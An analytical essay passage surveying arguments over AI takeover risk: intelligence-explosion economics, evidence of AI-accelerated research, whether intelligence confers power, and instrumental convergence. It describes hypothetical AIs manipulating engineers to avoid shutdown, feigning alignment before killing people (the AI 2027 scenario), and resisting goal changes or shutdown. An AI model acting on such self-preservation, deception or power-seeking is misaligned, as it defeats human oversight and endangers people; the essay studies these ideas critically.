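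Thorstad is most persuasive when he criticizes the arguments for an intelligence explosion. To support the idea that smarter designers build proportionally smarter machines, the philosopher David Chalmers gave one example, the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad points out that an example from the very start of computing is weak evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement. The effort spent on improving chips had grown eighteen-fold, but Bostrom assumed it had stayed roughly constant. So neither Chalmers nor Bostrom established that an explosion was likely. Thorstad's own evidence doesn't establish that it is unlikely either, and he says that some weaker economic claims about AI and growth deserve serious consideration.

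### How long each doubling takes

Economists avoid having to measure intelligence by measuring the amount of research instead. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each improvement takes more research than the one before. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Economists compare the two using *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles once.

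Doubling software quality requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before it. But if AI does all the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | Months for the first four doublings | Time to become about 1,000 times better |
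|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | about 6 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | a little over 3 years |

At *r* = 2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only about 41 months. At *r* = 0.5 progress continues forever but soon becomes too slow to matter. The table also assumes that *r* never changes, which is unlikely. As the easy improvements run out, *r* could fall below 1 and end an explosion that had already started, so the size of an explosion is as uncertain as whether one starts. This is a better version of Thorstad's point about fishing.

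The chip figures above imply an *r* of about 5, but software may not behave like chips. In 2024, Ege Erdil and two co-authors examined research on several kinds of software. Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that Erdil's team found *r* might be above 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied by field. In their 2025 model of a software explosion, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. That range covers every row of the table, from an explosion in about three years to none at all.

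Cunningham and his co-authors approached the question by measuring current AI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculated that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. The feedback is therefore about 60% as strong as self-sustaining progress requires, which corresponds to an *r* of roughly 0.6 for research that people and AI do together. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They also find that the gain has been rising, so the threshold could be close.

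In a note about the paper published by METR (2026), two of its authors list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. They see no overwhelming evidence for any of these possibilities and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their calculation therefore gives much more reason to doubt that a runaway process has begun than to doubt that one will begin later.

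### The compute bottleneck

The *r* model leaves out experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If a million AI researchers had only enough chips for a thousand, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists describe it with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labor, and the two have equal weight, then

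output = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 2*KL*/(*K* + *L*). One unit each of compute and labor produces an output of 1. If compute stays at one unit, ten units of labor raise output to 20/11, or about 1.8, and a hundred units raise it to 1.98. No amount of AI labor can raise it above 2 unless compute also increases.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labor | With 100 times | With unlimited labor |
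|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If compute is fixed, any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research output. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, by enough that human researchers alone could have caused one. They find this fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no ceiling, and an explosion again depends on whether *r* is above 1.

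The ceiling depends heavily on the exact elasticity, rising from 16 times the starting output at 0.8 to 512 times at 0.9. A skeptic who shows that compute is a bottleneck has therefore ruled out infinite growth, but perhaps not several years of very fast progress.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If firms respond to such a change by buying a lot more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean there is no ceiling.

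But the most advanced models also grew over those years, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could afford. These experiments had become more expensive relative to salaries. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

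So the same 27 data points, each covering one firm in one year, support opposite conclusions. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu had a reported ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every firm and year. They don't claim to know which estimate is right.

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ideas, design more informative tests, and use small models to predict what would happen in large ones. AI might do all of this much better than people. Spending data from before 2025 can't show how much better, because AI did little of the research then. Compute can also grow, because better AI earns money that can buy more chips, although building factories and power stations is slower than copying software.

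### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about self-improvement comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and published its assessment on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the estimate was 1.9 times, or about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

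METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This is evidence against the view that the feedback from AI to AI research is negligible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

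A doubled pace is not a runaway process, because a new tool can make a laboratory twice as fast and then leave it at that speed. Self-sustaining progress would have to keep speeding up even if the company stopped adding staff and chips, and nobody has tested this. People also remain in charge of the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes AI's role as mainly that of a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic's earlier account, *When AI builds itself*, also calls fully autonomous self-improvement "not inevitable".

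METR looked for the bottlenecks that Thorstad and others expect, and found no significant ones in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. That is a short period, and METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. But a skeptic whose argument depends on a bottleneck now has to explain why it would appear only later.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The index also favors tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison.

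Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But coding is only part of research, and METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes from standard economic models only that coding agents made researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate. The differences between these figures roughly fit the bottleneck argument, which holds that speeding up one part of the work makes the other parts matter more.

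### Pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its models' pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The paper gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

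This acceleration counts against the view that AI research was running out of good ideas, but it isn't strong evidence of self-improvement. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Automation's share may grow, since AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. OpenAI thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, by analogy with mathematics. The analogy is imperfect because AI researchers usually have to test an idea by running an experiment, which can mean training a large model, while mathematicians can check a proof without one.

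The curve may also mislead. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's worry that its shape is an artifact of how OpenAI took the measurements, though Mowshowitz doubts this. He also notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved a great deal through other methods.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made the same criticism with numbers in December, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 137, below o3. A sevenfold speedup in one measure therefore doesn't mean AI is improving seven times faster.

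AI capabilities had also sped up once before for reasons unrelated to a feedback loop. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that three of the four measures it examined had accelerated at around the time developers introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. The fourth measure, in which a model gets five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, stayed on its earlier trend. A single good idea can speed up progress for a while, so acceleration alone isn't evidence of self-improvement.

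### What agents can do on their own

Runaway self-improvement needs AI that can find improvements without much human help. METR tested this in July 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs around $2,500.

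Six AI models each started from a highly optimized version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains beyond random noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The best agents were cheaper than people at small budgets, but people were better value above roughly $3,300. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the agents' ideas usable but many of them unoriginal.

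The agents' returns fell off faster than people's as spending rose, as a skeptic would expect. However, the gap between the older and newer models is large, and stronger models have appeared since. Most of the easy improvements had also already been made when the contest began, which is realistic for mature software but perhaps not for a newer field of research.

Narayanan and Kapoor's two August case studies concern less structured work, namely open-ended research in which choosing the question is part of the job. They present the results only as "early evidence". The studies are part of their wider effort to test AI on long, messy tasks instead of benchmarks. If they are right that agents can't yet do such research, AI research had not been fully automated by August 2026, and an explosion that depends on full automation could not have begun. Two cases can't establish how long the obstacle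 will last. They also don't conflict with METR's finding at Anthropic, because an assistant that can't run a research project can still double the speed of the people who do.

Ramez Naam made a similar argument in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Forecasters often extrapolate from the length of the benchmark tasks that AI can complete, but Naam found that the real tasks AI completed at these companies were much shorter than the forecasts implied. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could finish 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam considers current AI impressive, and his data cover only a few months. But real research consists largely of messy tasks, so if AI improves mainly on tidy ones, the feedback loop is weaker than one would expect from benchmark scores.

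### Erdil's 20%

Erdil's forecast reflects this mixed evidence. He gives a chance of up to 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how far AI research can speed up without more chips, which depends on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine. New data on that elasticity could change both forecasts substantially.

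Thorstad thought it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, but Erdil, a skeptic in today's debate, puts the chance of an explosion within about two years at up to one in five. They differ partly because Erdil's version only requires AI to exceed the best human experts, while the singularity hypothesis requires it to surpass people by several orders of magnitude. Someone could therefore accept Erdil's estimate and still agree with Thorstad about the singularity hypothesis.

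The remaining 80% includes futures in which AI keeps improving quickly without an intelligence explosion. If progress stays at twice its old pace, a safety problem that would have become dangerous in ten years does so in five. Researchers then have half as long to solve it, though AI could offset this by speeding up their work too.

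## Doubts that intelligence gives power over the world

However fast AI improves, it could take over only if its abilities gave it power over people who were trying to stop it. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that AI systems already doing serious damage would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, while Thorstad gave 0.5%. Someone could reach a low estimate by doubting that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing, that more of it keeps helping, or that it is what makes anyone powerful.

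### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

In the September 2026 letter, Steven Pinker describes an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He thinks that people who fear a takeover imagine intelligence as a scale running from animals, through dull and clever people, to a machine that knows everything. He adds that a system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, so no amount of thought would make it omniscient. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock letter from the novelist, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, and asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?"

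Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He says that at some point the models will become more intelligent than people, and that his argument requires nothing more philosophical than that.

Alexander also offers evidence that abilities rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. The AI models that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores.

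This is good evidence against the idea that each new ability needs its own breakthrough. But newer models usually have more data and computing power than older ones, which would raise many scores at once even if the abilities had little else in common. The factor also reflects only the abilities that benchmarks test. No benchmark measures how well a model could persuade an army to change sides, so a rising average is weak evidence about that ability.

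Alexander accepts that AI is still uneven, better than people at some things and worse at others. He expects that if it keeps improving, it will eventually surpass people even at the things it does worst. Pinker's picture of separate mechanisms allows for some abilities to stall while others improve quickly. Evidence from a few generations of language models has not yet ruled out either outcome.

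Alexander borrows an argument from a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argued that no machine could be bigger than a person because size isn't a single quantity. Some people are tall and thin and others short and fat, a snake can be many feet long but only inches high, and a black hole can be "supermassive" and also a point. Yet a cruise ship is still bigger than a person, and Alexander's point is that a word can be vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones.

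The parody refutes the claim that "more intelligent than any human" is meaningless, but it doesn't show how much power such a machine would have. A machine can far exceed people in one respect and still be limited in what it can do, just as a cruise ship is far bigger than a person but can't leave the water.

Pinker's point about observation is harder to answer with a comparison to size. AI has had its most spectacular successes in mathematics, but a system can check a proof without looking at the world, so biology is a better test. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens points out that people's accuracy at predicting protein structures had plateaued at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. AlphaFold depended on observation, since it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. But human researchers had those structures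 too, and learned much less from them. A machine still needs data, but there may be much more to learn from the data people already have.

### Diminishing returns

Pinker's doubts go back at least to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and he repeated them in a 2023 correspondence with the political writer Richard Hanania. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that the case for danger relies on one dubious assumption after another and ignores the "messy and unanticipatable nuisances of the human and physical world".

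The correspondence began with Hanania's essay *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, published that February. He called himself a complete novice on AI and said his confidence was pretty low, but he made the argument about diminishing returns unusually clearly. He argued that some problems are so easy that extra intelligence doesn't help. Anyone above a modest level can understand that 5 × 5 = 25, and a genius can't understand it any better. Other problems are too hard for extra intelligence to help much. If asked how the United States could bring democracy to China, a person with an IQ of 120 will probably say something more sensible than a person with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would add much. He also argued that no level of intelligence would get Xi Jinping to resign and want to play American football instead.

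Hanania suspects that most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to make a difference. He thinks people overlook these problems because they focus on the few tasks, such as making discoveries in theoretical physics, at which a genius succeeds and a merely clever person fails.

He then asks how a machine in Silicon Valley could take over the world. It might practice in a simulation, as computers did to master chess, where the simulation is the same as the game. But a simulation of world politics is useful only if it resembles world politics, and the machine couldn't test that without already having a good deal of control. Social systems also get complicated quickly as people are added, since three people at a party form three pairs but six form 15.

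The machine might instead improvise, first manipulating a few engineers so that they didn't switch it off, then gaining control of the company, and then looking for bigger opportunities. Hanania replies that every step would be harder than the last and would give people more time to respond, perhaps with other AI systems. He suggests that a sufficiently intelligent machine would foresee this and settle for making its company more efficient.

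The economist Tyler Cowen largely agreed. In Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023), he connected the argument to Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner could collect it. Cowen also observed that the best basketball players often aren't the best at any single skill, because success depends on how they combine their skills. He compared AGI, which he didn't expect to happen, to a player who leads the league in free throws.

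Many readers objected that Hanania had made the machine's task too difficult. He had imagined it working its way up through normal politics, but he acknowledged in a follow-up that it might instead find a way to kill everyone, or threaten to. Killing people requires much less understanding of them than governing them does. This is a strong reply to the argument about social complexity, but the machine would still face physical obstacles. It would need a weapon and, afterwards, a way to keep its power stations running.

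### When a small advantage is enough

Hanania may be right that returns to intelligence diminish, but even a small advantage can decide a contest with many rounds. A player with a 55% chance of winning each point wins a match of 101 points about 84% of the time, and a match of 1,001 points about 99.9% of the time.

In Go, slightly better choices add up because a game contains many moves. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction to the case for extinction risk, note that within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They conclude that capability has no ceiling at the human level, which is clearly true for board games.

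Forecasting is a different kind of task, because chance limits even a perfect forecaster. One common measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gives and what happens, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who knows this will have an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who mistakenly says 60% will have an expected score of 0.22. Knowing the exact odds brings only a tiny improvement, at least on events like this one. (A trader who could bet on thousands of such events might still get rich from it.)

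A takeover would combine both kinds of task, and its steps would depend on one another. If a plan needs ten steps to succeed and each has a 90% chance, the whole plan has a 35% chance. Raising each step to 99% raises the total to 90%, so small gains at each step can make a large difference to the plan even when they look like diminishing returns. But a single step with a 1% chance keeps the total below 1% however well the machine does the others, so whether a plan contains such a step matters more than how quickly returns diminish on average.

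This weakens Hanania's argument from the number of impossible problems. An AI seeking power could look for a route with no impossible steps, rather than having to solve a random selection of problems. Its human opponents would also face the complexity that Hanania describes. Politicians win elections with crude models of the voters, and an AI would only need a better model than theirs.

An AI trying to seize power would have to get its plan right without much practice. Go programs became superhuman by playing millions of games against themselves, and they could keep playing after every loss. An AI that fails in its first attempt to seize power may not get a second. It could rehearse some parts of the plan, such as breaking into a copy of a company's software, but not the response of a frightened government.

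### Authority and trust

Many people define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of situations, so intelligence brings power by definition. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, notes that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived under this definition. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas instead, it isn't closely related to power, since physicists don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate.

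Patel still thinks intelligence matters. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to beat everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition, and finds this more plausible than one AI outthinking all of humanity.

People could still lose power that way. A reader of the essay added that AI makes Patel's distinction between individuals and societies less reassuring, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model. If the copies shared a goal, they could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social skill, which human societies have to find in different people. But no one would automatically trust the copies, so they would have to earn trust, fake it or manage without it.

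The blogger oliviahelens replies to Patel that powerful people do take full advantage of intelligence, by hiring the physicists. An AI with money could hire people too. The blogger therefore treats intelligence as necessary but not sufficient for power, which is close to Patel's view.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most detailed version of the argument that power depends on more than intelligence. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, presents the argument as a worldview and describes what they consider the median outcome. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and think it matters much more than intelligence for judging AI's effects. They think people get their power from their tools, and that AI is another tool. They also find superintelligence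 "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

Their argument about speed separates the development of AI from its use. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example of each stage and list what slows it down.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and abilities | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
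| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor | Models do unreliably what they can do in principle, and the last part of a problem is often the hardest |
| Early adoption | Individuals start using the products | People make simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and some uses raise safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Organizations and societies change to suit the technology | Extreme personalization | Companies have to reorganize, and laws and norms have to change |

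Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates the stages with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

Better AI mostly speeds up the first stage. Electric motors did little for factories until owners rearranged the work around them, and air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if it improves rapidly.

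Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which requires people to change what they do. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

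Events since then partly support them. By the end of 2025, AI still assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks, but programming changed much faster. Programmers work entirely on computers and can often test a result within seconds, so the limits in the table may be weakest there.

The framework also gives a different answer to the worry about self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI can't remove an outside obstacle, such as a licensing law or a shortage of real-world data, by improving its own design. They acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, but this is well short of recursive self-improvement and concerns only the first row of the table.

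### Predictions about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far outperforms people at chess, where speed of calculation is decisive, but think few real tasks are like that. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

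Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for success in forecasting contests, so they are unlikely to be the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never assumed biology set the limit. They think a trained team with good data can already predict nearly everything about a forecasting question that isn't due to chance, and that AI will make such teams even better.

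This answer depends on comparing AI with people who have AI to help them. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that the comparison is unfair, because any improvement in AI then also counts as an improvement in the people. After Garry Kasparov lost at chess to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted teams of one person and one computer, and argued until at least 2017 that such teams could beat the strongest computer alone. According to oliviahelens, the person had stopped contributing anything by about 2013. A person who adds nothing to a team isn't in control of it in any useful sense, even if the team is more capable than ever.

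The same blogger considers both predictions already wrong or about to be. An AI that forecasts elections slightly better than the best human team would gain little power from it, as the Brier scores above suggest. Persuasion is much more worrying, because people can be talked into giving away authority, money and access. If AI became much better than people at persuasion, Patel's point that power depends on trust would be less reassuring.

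### Whether electricity is the right comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer, after accounting for hours of use and the high price of early PCs. One critic, oliviahelens, thinks social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons, and that these took off within years rather than decades. The survey behind the PC comparison also leaves out businesses that connect AI directly to their own software, which may be the heaviest users.

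A deeper objection is that earlier technologies helped people think and act, while AI can do some of the thinking and acting itself. If past predictions of a complete break were always a reason to expect continuity, nobody could ever predict a real break, even an imminent one. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is evidence about those institutions, but it doesn't establish what the technology will be able to do once they have adopted it.

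Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, because their main claim is about pace. Slow change would give people time to notice problems and correct them. But people might not use that time well, and gradual change can still end with machines making most of the important decisions. The historical comparison is therefore better evidence about when AI will become powerful than about who will be in charge then.

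### Attackers and resilience

Organizations take time to adopt AI because they have to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and avoid expensive mistakes. Criminals face fewer of these constraints. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

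The concession considerably limits the argument about speed. It presumably also applies to an AI system pursuing its own aims, which wouldn't have to wait for a company to approve a new way of working either. For these dangers, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

Kapoor and Narayanan want society to prepare by building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. The alternative is nonproliferation, or trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nonproliferation has been partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They also fear that governments would need ever more intrusive powers to keep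 the restrictions working.

Kapoor and Narayanan's favorite precedent is computer security. When worms began spreading across the internet, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Software makers paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Tools for finding flaws have been "superhuman" for years, and defenders benefited from them because they were free to use. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, since 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

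To prevent biological attacks, they propose measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and society can make each of these harder to get no matter which AI models exist.

This is a sensible program, but the speed limits in their own table apply to it. Hospitals and schools adopt new technology slowly, while attackers can start using a new model the day they get it. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming, and blame its many veto points and cumbersome procedures. Their optimism therefore depends on work that governments have mostly not done. The few extra months that they think nonproliferation could provide would also help a slow defender more than a fast one.

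### A laboratory and a computer network

Two experiments published in 2026 tested how far AI's abilities carry over into real tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on attempts by two OpenAI models to break into its hardest simulated company network.

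| | Biology trial | Network test |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Novices, some with help from AI | AI models without human help |
| Models | From mid-2025 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, from late 2026 |
| Setting | A real laboratory | A simulated network, hardened against attack |
| Result | AI made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks | Both models succeeded in every completed run |
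| Conditions | Participants had to carry out the steps themselves | Safeguards off, no active defenders, and extra starting access because of a setup error |

AI was very capable where everything happened inside computers and made no clear difference where people had to handle real materials. This fits Pinker's view, but the trials differ in too many other ways to show that handling real materials caused the gap. The models in the network test were more than a year newer, and a year matters a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded on the same network. The biology trial also measured how much AI helped beginners, while the network test measured what AI could do alone.

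"No significant difference" doesn't mean no effect. If half of the 153 participants had AI help, and about half of the others completed a given task, AI would have had to raise the success rate by roughly 16 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. A smaller benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The network result, in contrast, may overstate what AI can do, because a company with alert staff might have noticed the intrusion and shut it down.

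There are still good reasons to expect digital tasks to be easier for AI. A model can act directly on a network, get a result within seconds, and try again thousands of times at almost no cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for the whole attack was $168. In a laboratory, an experiment can take days, a failure may have several possible causes, and materials run out. Some of the necessary skill is also hard to put into words. A model may be able to describe the correct procedure but not detect that a novice is holding the pipette badly.

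The gap may close. Better models could give better instructions or watch through a camera, and robots could eventually do the manual work instead of the novice. An AI could also use its digital abilities to get physical ones, by stealing money, paying a laboratory for work or hiring people who don't know whom they are working for. Each of these would expose it to people and institutions that might notice, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan want to strengthen the checks at those points.

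The *AI 2027* scenario, which Pinker quotes at the start of the November essay, gets around the physical obstacle in another way. The AI waits until people believe that alignment has been solved, meanwhile curing most diseases and ending poverty. It then covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills nearly everyone only after it no longer needs them. It gains its power largely through the trust and adoption that Patel, Narayanan and Kapoor consider essential. Slow adoption would delay this outcome, but would prevent it only if people stopped handing over factories and power stations before the machines could run them alone.

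## Doubts that AI systems would turn against people

Machines that run factories and power stations would be dangerous mainly if they acted against the people who gave them control. Yann LeCun sees no reason to expect that. In the 2019 *Scientific American* article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people wish to dominate because of evolution, which AI never had to go through.

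LeCun compares species to argue that intelligence does not imply a drive to dominate. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves live in hierarchies and have this drive, while orangutans, which are clever but not very social, lack it. Among people, the smartest are seldom in charge. A politician's staff may be smarter than the politician and still have no desire to take over, and LeCun expects AI systems to be subordinate in the same way.

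Steven Pinker, quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), complains that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else.

This is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, though Pinker infers that an intelligent machine needn't be hostile, while Bostrom infers that it needn't be kind. Melanie Mitchell disagrees with both. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. If Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't determine goals, her hope has as little support as the fears he criticizes.

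The argument from evolution also has a gap, because training is itself a selection process, although it selects for success at tasks rather than for offspring. If persistence or gaining access to more computers helps a system succeed, training may favor those behaviors without any struggle for survival. Whether it does depends on how training works, which the example of orangutans can't show.

The standard reply to LeCun and Pinker is instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as survival and resources, would serve almost any goal, so an AI could seek them without a built-in drive to do so. Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008, and Bostrom did later. Swoboda and colleagues also list better cognitive abilities and keeping one's present goals among these means. For example, a system that is trying to cure malaria will expect fewer cures if someone rewrites its goal, so it has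 a reason to prevent the change even though nobody designed it to value keeping its goals.

### The shutdown example

Alexander Turner and four colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). For example, suppose an AI can either allow people to shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes are assigned different rewards at random, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best in one case out of four and staying on is best in three. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

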